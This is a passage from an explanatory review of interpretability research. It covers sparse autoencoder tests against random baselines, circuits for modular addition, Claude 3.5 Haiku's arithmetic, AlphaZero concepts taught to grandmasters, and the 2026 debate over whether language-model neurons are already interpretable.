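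One popular test barely distinguishes the normal SAE from partly random ones. It finds the single latent that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately that latent classifies them. The normal SAE and the one with fixed random directions both scored 0.70, and the one with a random encoder scored 0.65, while guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of latents, since some of the tens of thousands will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

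They also tested normal SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, a Top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but the three other designs recovered almost none while still explaining about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, every design explained about 71% of the variance. Top-k recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. This fits Peng and colleagues' recovery principle that a dictionary finds common features first.

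### Which tests tell trained from untrained

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. If a new design clearly outperformed the random variants, they would consider that stronger evidence that it had found real features.

Human labels appear to make a better test. Klotz and colleagues compared their trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. In both cases, the label match dropped clearly and the response to edited images fell to nearly zero, but the Monosemanticity Score hardly changed. Another measure, which checks whether images close together in the image model stay close in the SAE, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

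But a completely untrained SAE is an easier baseline to beat than the variant whose directions could move within a limit. The image model was also trained in every condition, so these results do not answer Heap and colleagues' question about random networks. Evidence on that question comes from earlier work they describe, in which Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers that had learned chess and found much more meaningful structure than in random transformers. Concepts that the input does not spell out are a more demanding test. In language, a rare concept often has its own rare word, which even a random network passes along, but a list of chess moves contains no word for a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once.

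*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating explanations as statistical estimates and testing them against explicit alternatives. A latent that seems to represent tennis, for example, might instead respond to the word "tennis", to players' names, or to sport in general. These explanations predict different activity on a text about a padel match or a report that mentions "Djokovic" but not tennis.

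### When the label fits and the latent does not

The "references to coffee" latent reported by Ronge and colleagues is also active on "coffin". Even a random network can have latents for word fragments such as "coff", so a match between the latent's label and coffee would not show that the model had learned what coffee is.

The same study found other misleading labels. A latent described as "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" was also active on other words containing "mor". Another, labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", was active on passages about loud noise and new ideas, as expected, but also on one about a photographer adjusting the exposure of a sunset picture. Turning this latent down suppressed the word "exposure" in photography as well. The latent behaved consistently, and a simpler label, "the word 'exposure' in any sense",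 would have described it better.

Other labels passed their tests. When Ronge and colleagues strongly turned up a latent for regret and sadness, the model continued "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with a melancholy story. They also tested the well-behaved coffee latent in layer 18 on sentences in four grades of relevance, from quantum physics to a cappuccino in a busy coffeehouse, and its activation rose with each grade. But a latent for the letters "coff" would also respond more to a coffeehouse than to quantum physics. The test can distinguish a latent for coffee from one for those letters only if it includes sentences that mention coffee drinks without using the letters, or sentences that use them in an unrelated word such as "coffin".

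## Networks that compute with concepts people do not use

A test against human labels can only find concepts that people have already labelled. A unit that matches none of them may still do something precise that nobody thought to test for. The clearest examples come from small networks that have been reverse-engineered almost completely, because researchers can compare the whole mechanism with how a person would do the task.

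### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition means adding two numbers, dividing by a fixed number called the modulus, and keeping the remainder. On a clock, the modulus is 12, so a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. A person adds 10 and 3 to get 13, then subtracts 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and found that it uses neither step.

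The network first turns each number into an angle. For a number a and modulus P, it computes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/P and k is a whole number that sets the frequency. With k = 1 the numbers lie around a circle in order, like the hours on a clock. Other frequencies place them on the circle in a different order. The attention and MLP layers then combine the values for the two numbers:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

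sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

These two values give the position of the sum on the circle. Finally, the network scores every possible answer c with

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.

For 10 + 3 with modulus 12 and k = 1, each step is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The cosine of the sum is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the sine is −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, which is the position of 1. The next table shows the scores for all possible answers, with a second frequency added.

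| Possible answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 or 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 or 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 or 9 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 6 or 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.13 higher than the highest-scoring wrong answers, and adding a second frequency raises that gap to 1. The network for modulus 113 used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

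The evidence for this mechanism is unusually strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores clearly raised the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. The activations of 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a single-frequency formula, and replacing them with the formula's values did not change the network's accuracy.

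The circuit as a whole meets Freiesleben's definition of representing addition, but its parts have no everyday names. For example, a unit that follows cos(wa) with k = 14 has a period of 113/14, or about 8.07. It peaks at 0, 8, 16 and 24, but from 65 onwards its peaks fall one above the multiples of 8. An analyst who tested only small numbers could therefore wrongly label the unit "multiples of 8".

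Cosines are a human concept, and anyone who remembers some trigonometry can follow the network's method, but using cosines to add whole numbers is unfamiliar.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this procedure the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* and argue that similar networks can learn a different one. They trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which gives both numbers the same weight whatever they are. The Clock has to multiply values that come from different numbers. Ordinary attention can help do this, but constant attention can only add or average the values.

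The network with constant attention also placed the numbers on circles, but then took the midpoint between the two points. On a 12-hour dial, 10 and 3 add up to 1, and their midpoint is (0.25, 0.07). The numbers 7 and 6 also add up to 1, and their midpoint is (−0.93, −0.25). The two midpoints are on opposite sides of the centre but on the same line through it. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one such line, so the network only has to find which line a midpoint is on. The areas around these lines look like slices, so the researchers call this procedure the Pizza.

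In the Pizza, each score is multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. This is 0.97 for 7 and 6 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3. For 10 and 4, which are opposite each other on the dial, the midpoint is the centre, so every possible answer scores zero and the circle gives no information about the sum. People don't find 10 + 4 harder than 7 + 6 for this reason. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. On a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in this network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

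In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that these are two algorithms. They grouped all the neurons that share a frequency and studied each group as a whole, both in the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and in hundreds of new ones. In both kinds of network, the inputs to a group's neurons formed the same flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance, as expected from the Pizza. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. The shape differed only in a network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding or averaging them first. It was a torus, which becomes the disc when flattened.

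McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe what all these networks have in common at a more abstract level. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how a number can be recovered from its remainders. For example, 45 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 6 when divided by 13. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors like this, so the networks use a similar but approximate method. Each neuron is active on a set of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles, and the right answer is where the sets overlap. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

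An analyst who compares a network with human concepts could therefore describe the same network as a clock, a pizza or an approximate version of an ancient theorem. The dispute is partly about how much detail an account of an algorithm should include. It also gives a reason to be careful with familiar pictures such as the clock, because the Clock formula describes the final scores well but may be wrong about how the neurons produce them.

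Similar mechanisms appear in other kinds of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and trigonometric identities in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, a curve that circles while moving forward. Their interventions on the helix affected the models' addition and subtraction. They propose that the models add using a version of the Clock, but the dispute over small networks is a reason to treat this proposal with caution.

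### Mental arithmetic in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers addition problems such as 36 + 59. It used attribution graphs, which map how active features influence one another and the output.

The model adds the two numbers along two parallel paths. One path uses their approximate sizes to estimate a total of about 92. The other uses only their last digits and contains features that act like entries in an addition table. For example, one feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

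When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The attribution graph showed no carrying. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic during training.

The units in this case are fairly close to human ones. Children memorise that 6 + 9 ends in 5, and adults estimate totals. But the model combines these units differently from people, who normally work from right to left and carry when they want an exact answer. Checking the latents one at a time would have found mostly sensible labels and missed this difference. The case also shows that a model's own account is poor evidence about which concepts it uses. The model may still carry digits in some part of the computation that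 the graph missed, because the method captures only part of what the model does.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In arithmetic, the network uses a different method from people, who already have a good one. Chess lets researchers test whether a network has useful concepts that even experts lack. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player.

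*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from AlphaZero's activations, although it trained without human games. The match with human concepts may be weaker where a network does its most advanced processing. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers this fell to between 50 and 65%. The deeper layers may have discarded information that the network no longer needed for choosing a move, so the lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that they contain new concepts.

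Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for new concepts directly. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero chooses moves by searching through possible continuations, so for each position the researchers had the continuation it preferred and others that it judged worse. They then looked for a vector v with few nonzero entries such that

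v · z⁺ is higher than v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activation along the preferred continuation and z⁻ the activation along a worse one. A vector of this kind captures something that increases as AlphaZero carries out its plan. In other cases they reversed the inequality, to capture something that the plan avoids.

Most of these vectors were of little use, because they stood for known ideas or applied to a single position. The researchers filtered them in two steps:

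- To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than a fifth of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It had to learn more than it did from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- To test whether a concept was new, they compared how well its vector could be rebuilt from directions common in AlphaZero's games and from directions common in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always did better. This step removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

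The second filter measures novelty only indirectly. It shows that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, but grandmasters might understand an idea and rarely get the chance to use it.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. Next, they studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. A solution counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

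| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved for eight concepts, stayed level for three and got worse for two. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, since the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for these results. The gain is therefore less certain, though probably still greater than zero.

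More seriously, the grandmasters had no control condition like the one for the early version of AlphaZero. They might have improved as much after studying random positions from AlphaZero's games, just by learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who constantly look for unusual ideas. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

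One puzzle gives an idea of what the grandmasters were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The bishop took an extra move to get there, but the pawn's advance weakened Black's king. White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, whereas without the pawn's advance the same sacrifice would have left White losing. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but the way AlphaZero combined them surprised the grandmaster. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

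### Features in models of proteins, cells and planets

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts relevant to biology, so an unfamiliar feature could be a discovery. But so far, most features that researchers can explain match concepts biologists already had. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) describes studies in which SAEs trained on protein models recovered well-known binding sites and structural motifs.

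Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, studied a small model trained on the amino acid sequences of antibodies. They looked for latents that match either the loops that largely determine what an antibody binds to or the inherited gene segments that encode the antibody. A latent for one of these loops was active almost only within that loop, while the best-matching neuron was active all over the sequence.

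Their standard for a match depends on how common a concept is. A latent that is always active has an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of cases in which the concept is present. A latent counts as a match if its F1 is at least 0.2 above this. It therefore needs an F1 of 0.87 to match a concept present in half of the cases, but only 0.3 for one present in 5% of cases. This rule is fair to rare concepts, but a match can be quite loose. The researchers call the threshold somewhat arbitrary.

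In an ordinary Top-k SAE, latents that matched a gene well did not reliably steer the model towards sequences with that gene. Ordered SAEs, a stricter relative of the Matryoshka design, found latents that did, but these had more complicated patterns of activity and so were harder to label.

The study checked only these two kinds of label, so it reveals little about the rest of the dictionary. For example, a latent for how well an antibody dissolves would have matched neither, even though drug developers use that concept.

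A feature can also be a real part of a model and still be misleading about nature. Posner and colleagues describe work on models of single cells, where the models' circuits reflected which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes regulate others. They also describe models that accurately predicted the paths of planets without learning Newton's laws. They argue that interpretability explains the model rather than the world. An unfamiliar feature in such a model might be a useful shortcut for prediction but have no value as a scientific concept.

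### Three readings of an unmatched feature

Suppose a latent in an antibody model is active at positions that match no label. It could represent a real concept that people lack, or one that biologists have but nobody included in the labels, as when the annotators in the bird study overlooked a striped breast. It could also be an artefact of the SAE, such as a compound of several features or a pattern that would also appear in a network with random weights.

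Three tests can help tell these apart. The first is to retrain the SAE with a different seed, train another on an untrained network, and change the latent to see whether the model's output changes consistently. The second is to show specialists some of the sequences that activate the latent, have them describe what these have in common, and check whether their description predicts the latent's activity on new sequences. The third is to let people study examples and see whether they learn to recognise new ones, even if they cannot describe them.

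| Reading | Stable, specific to the trained network and causally active | Specialists can describe it in existing terms | People can learn it from examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept people lack | Yes | No | Yes |
| Concept missing from the labels | Yes | Yes | They already know it |
| Artefact | No | Perhaps, by coincidence | Perhaps, but to no purpose |

The order of the tests matters because people can find a pattern in almost anything, so a specialist's convincing description of a latent means little if the latent disappears in the next training run. The last test needs a comparison group that studies unrelated examples, which the chess study lacked. Failing the stability test is not conclusive, since training runs can produce different individual latents that lie in the same region.

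Even when a latent in a scientific model qualifies as a new concept, it still needs to be tested in the laboratory. For example, biologists could alter the positions a latent marks in a real antibody and measure whether binding or stability changes. Without such an experiment, they would have learned about the model but perhaps not about antibodies.

### Whether people can learn what the network knows

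A unit could also pass the stability test even though neither the specialists nor the learners could understand it. Researchers disagree about how common such units are likely to be. Schut and colleagues, who include Been Kim of Google DeepMind, picture human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles. They criticise interpretability research for trying to force all machine knowledge into the overlap, and are optimistic that people can extend their own circle instead. They note that any description of a new concept will sound like existing ones, because words carry old ideas, so a truly new concept may need a new word.

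On a more pessimistic view, some units have no short description. Bereska and Gavves, in a review cited by Ronge and colleagues, see no principled reason why SAE features should make sense to people, and think features might become harder to interpret as models grow. The opposing natural abstraction hypothesis is that people and networks tend to converge on similar concepts.

Modular addition gives some support to the optimists. In the network Nanda and colleagues studied, a single neuron's activity forms waves across a grid of 12,769 pairs of numbers, and no everyday concept explains them. Yet a few lines of trigonometry describe most of what the network does. Failure to find a short description is therefore weak evidence that none exists. But finding this one took a great deal of work by hand, for a network with a single layer and a single task, and 79 of the 512 neurons still did not fit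 the single-frequency formula closely.

The chess results are harder to interpret. The grandmasters apparently learned something from examples alone, but the researchers found it difficult to label the concepts without oversimplifying them. They say it is not obvious exactly what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. They also kept only concepts that another network could learn from a few examples, so the study cannot show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Other people may also be unable to learn what a world champion can learn from a dozen puzzles.

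A new word would help only if people used it consistently. To test this, researchers could teach two groups the word using different examples of the concept, then ask both groups to sort the same new cases. If the groups agreed with each other and with the network's unit, the word would have a shared meaning, even if nobody could define it. People already use many ordinary words, such as "game" and "chair", without being able to define them exactly. If the groups applied the word differently, naming the unit would not have given people the concept.

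## Whether single neurons already match concepts

Many of the mismatches described so far could come from the sparse autoencoder (SAE) rather than the network under study. If a network's own neurons matched concepts, analysts would not need SAEs. Neurons also don't depend on an analyst's choice of seed or dictionary size. By 2023, however, most researchers had given up on reading language models neuron by neuron. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, reopened the question in October 2026 with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay presented as a working hypothesis.

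### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. It became famous through *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article that showed it responding to both cat faces and car fronts. One way to study such a neuron is to have a program adjust an image until it activates the neuron as strongly as possible. The article warned that this generally yields a single extreme example, while real images can cover the whole range of activations. Its appendix adds that when neurons in layer 4e react to several concepts, the concepts usually look alike, so even in 2017 there was reason to look for a visual link between the cats and the cars.

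Olah, Cammarata and others presented a second example in 2020. InceptionV1 had a neuron for cars, and its signal seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs in the next layer. The researchers interpreted this as superposition, in which the network stored "car" across the dog neurons so that later layers could recover it.

Early results for language models were worse. When Bricken and colleagues had the neurons of their one-layer model rated for interpretability, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used one language model to explain the neurons of another. In 2023, the project found about 1.7% of those neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

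*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, from the same year, was more encouraging. It probed for over 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers used combinations of a few neurons to represent many features in superposition, but middle layers had neurons that each seemed dedicated to a single higher-level feature of the context. The median score of 0 came from a one-layer model, which has no middle layers, so it may be a poor guide to larger models.

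### Rereading the cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata now thinks that he and others misread both image examples. Leiphone's Chinese news report on the essay, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how his team re-examined them. InceptionV1's training images include many cats and dogs, so a program that maximises a neuron's activation tends to add fur and whiskers whether or not the neuron depends on them. The team kept the program close to the activations that real images produce. They also looked at the images that lower the neuron's value most.

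They concluded that neuron 55 detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat raise its activation. Round faces, balls and wheels lower it. The fireboats are the best evidence, because a neuron that detected cats or cars would not be expected to respond to them. A full test would also keep the object but change its shape, for instance by turning a cat until its face no longer forms a V.

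In the other example, the team traced the car signal and cut connections to see what depended on them. They found that the supposed dog neurons respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera, and that their signal feeds into the circuits for both cars and dogs. On this reading, the network was recording the car's pose. Cammarata adds that no later neuron reads out the combination in which "car" was supposedly hidden, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

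These corrections remove two well-known pieces of evidence for superposition in InceptionV1. They matter less for language models, where there is other evidence for superposition, such as the neuron Bricken and colleagues found that responds to academic citations and Korean text.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with design changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but in the new version 99 to 100% were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that all of them were broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

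The improvement is striking, but the last layer of an image classifier is a likely place to find human concepts. InceptionV1 is trained to sort pictures into a thousand categories that people chose, and its last layer feeds directly into that decision. The middle layers of a language model are not trained to match a set of categories like this.

In a more extreme test, Leiphone reports, the team cut layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were readable and covered more than before, although they should have been hard to interpret if networks combine unrelated features when they run out of neurons. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each detected curves at a particular angle.

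But superposition works well only for features that are rarely active together, and curves and round shapes appear in nearly every photograph. Someone who accepts superposition could therefore also have expected the network to merge them. Narrowing a layer whose features are rare would be a fairer test.

### How a neuron acquires several meanings

Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" to explain the neurons that still seem to mix concepts. In this account, a neuron first detects something narrow, then extends to related things, and from those to others, as training continues. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". An analyst who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Leiphone gives a longer chain from an image model, in which a neuron for rapeseed flowers came to respond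 to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli.

Under superposition, a network could have combined its concepts in many almost equally good ways, so an analyst who knows one of a neuron's meanings can infer almost nothing about the others. Cammarata's recursive generalization hypothesis predicts that the other meanings will be close to the first. He retrained the original InceptionV1 design and tracked the neurons he found hardest to interpret. As his hypothesis predicts, they came to respond to things close to what they already responded to.

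However, ruling out superposition would not be enough to establish this hypothesis. The four-input calculation by Bricken and colleagues, described in the first section, shows that training can favour a neuron with two unrelated meanings even without superposition. A chain of sensible steps can also connect very different things. Rapeseed and broccoli belong to the same plant family, but an image classifier receives only pictures, and no short visual description fits rapeseed, broccoli and dogs while excluding most other things. Knowing that each step was reasonable does little to help someone identify what is in the picture.

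### Poles and the audit of Qwen3-32B

Most current language models use a kind of neuron that can output large negative numbers as well as large positive ones. It computes two weighted sums of its input, which researchers call the gate and the up value, and combines them as follows:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

SiLU is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative, so a positive gate lets the up value through and a negative gate nearly blocks it.

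| Gate | Up value | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 7.9 |
| 4 | −2 | −7.9 |
| −4 | 2 | −0.14 |
| −4 | −2 | 0.14 |

The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector w to the residual stream, so an activation of 7.9 adds 7.9w and an activation of −7.9 subtracts 7.9w. Positive and negative activations are the neuron's two poles, and different inputs can produce each. InceptionV1's neurons do not output negative numbers, so the negative pole of its neuron 55 means the images that most strongly suppress that neuron.

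In preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

Counting by pole makes neurons look simpler than counting by neuron would. If 90% of poles have one main function and a neuron's two poles are independent, 81% of neurons would have one main function at each pole, and most of those would still have two functions in total. The two poles might instead be opposites on a single scale, such as V shapes and round shapes, and then it would be fair to say the neuron measures one thing. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and 3.3 million poles, so the 2 to 4% of poles that remain unexplained amount to roughly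 65,000 to 130,000.

The percentages depend heavily on how weak an activation has to be before the analyst ignores it, as Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote. A neuron for Donald Trump is weakly active on MAGA hats and on people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic is weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. When he counts only strong activations, in small samples, he estimates that about 97% of poles are not arbitrary mixtures. Errors in the tools can also make a neuron look less coherent than it is. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because the software looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often active just before the word "boat".

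*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026), by contrast, reports that even the neurons most strongly tied to one concept were consistently polysemantic across various language models. But different concepts tended to produce different strengths of activation, with little overlap. Suppose a neuron's activation is 8 to 10 on the Titanic and 3 to 5 on steam engines. An analyst who ignores everything below 6 will count one concept, and one who includes everything above 2 will count two. Both counts are correct for their thresholds, so the two studies may disagree less than their wording suggests.

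The essay drew enthusiasm and some sharp criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, quotes several researchers who had doubts. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the study of modular addition described earlier, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

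Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Someone could know what every neuron in a model responds to and still not know how a million of them together produce an answer. Cammarata says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Potts's objection was fair for the language-model part of the essay, which gave an estimate without fully explaining the method, but Goodfire published a more technical study nearly four weeks later.

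### How many neurons a model needs for each token

That study is *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. An additional shared expert processes every token.

To test how much the model depends on weak activations, the researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero on each token. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2.0, that would be a rise of 0.058, which typically lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 6%. They also found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This is the best available argument for setting a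 high threshold when counting a neuron's functions, since the rest of its activations have little effect on the model.

The 92.2% figure comes from one model and leaves out the shared expert. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen of them are dense, meaning they have no experts. The test let loss rise by at most 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep.

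| Family of dense models | Smallest and largest size | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 and 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 and 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 and 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 and 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons that a model must keep falls as models get larger, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it must keep still grows about twentyfold. Which trend matters depends on the task. A low share lets an analyst ignore most of the network on any one token, but the number determines how much is left to explain, and 286,000 neurons for one token is far more than anyone can examine.

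inneratom-ai also corrected the figure for Goodfire's model. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. If all the neurons are ranked together instead, it needs 12% to stay within the same loss. That is still quite sparse, and much sparser than the largest Gemma 3.

The router may account for some of the apparent cleanness of expert neurons. If a router sends mostly legal text to one expert, that expert's neurons will be active mostly on legal words because they rarely receive anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups of tokens formed by k-means, a standard clustering method, and neurons looked almost as selective within the new groups. The test did not include Goodfire's model, in which the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

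None of this directly contradicts the estimate that 90% of poles have one main job, because a neuron can have a single job and still be one of hundreds of thousands that a prediction requires. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the estimate. It credits the research group Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be sparse and faithful to the model.

### Grouping a neuron's activity into modes

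Tigges and colleagues count a neuron's functions by its connections to other neurons, not by whether the texts that activate it share a topic. When a neuron activates strongly, they trace which earlier neurons caused the activation and which later neurons it affected. They then group activations with similar connections and call each group a mode. A neuron might be active on two texts that seem unrelated and still have one mode, because the same earlier neurons activate it and it affects the same later ones.

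Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. One neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Some neurons had several modes, and the researchers accept that some are genuinely polysemantic. They claim that neurons have few important modes, which is more modest than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

Modes bring the analysis closer to a causal match than lists of texts do. But the number of modes depends on how similar two cases must be to be grouped together, and a looser standard produces fewer modes. The study therefore includes random-direction baselines. A random direction in a set of 4,096 neurons gives each neuron a weight of about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, so it blends small contributions from every active neuron. If these blends had as few modes as real neurons do, the low count would come from the clustering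 method and not from the neurons. SAEs were tested on random networks for the same reason, and good scores turned out to be easy to get.

AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers tested these in three ways:

- A language model used the description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
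- A language model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token. The researchers removed the neuron and put the predicted values in its place, which undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. This test covered only strong activations.
- A language model used the description to write new text. Some of this text activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

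The first test is fairly easy because it uses random text for comparison. Few random passages are about any sport, so the description "sports" would distinguish the passages that activate a tennis neuron from random ones almost as well as "tennis" would. A harder test would include passages about similar topics, such as badminton.

Even a judge with 95% accuracy can raise many false alarms if a neuron is rarely active. Suppose the neuron is active in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron is active. The judge correctly flags 95 of the active passages and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 others, so only 16% of the flagged passages activate the neuron. The second and third tests are more convincing. A description that lets a model undo most of the damage captures something about when the neuron matters, and a description that leads to new text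 with record activation does more than summarize old examples.

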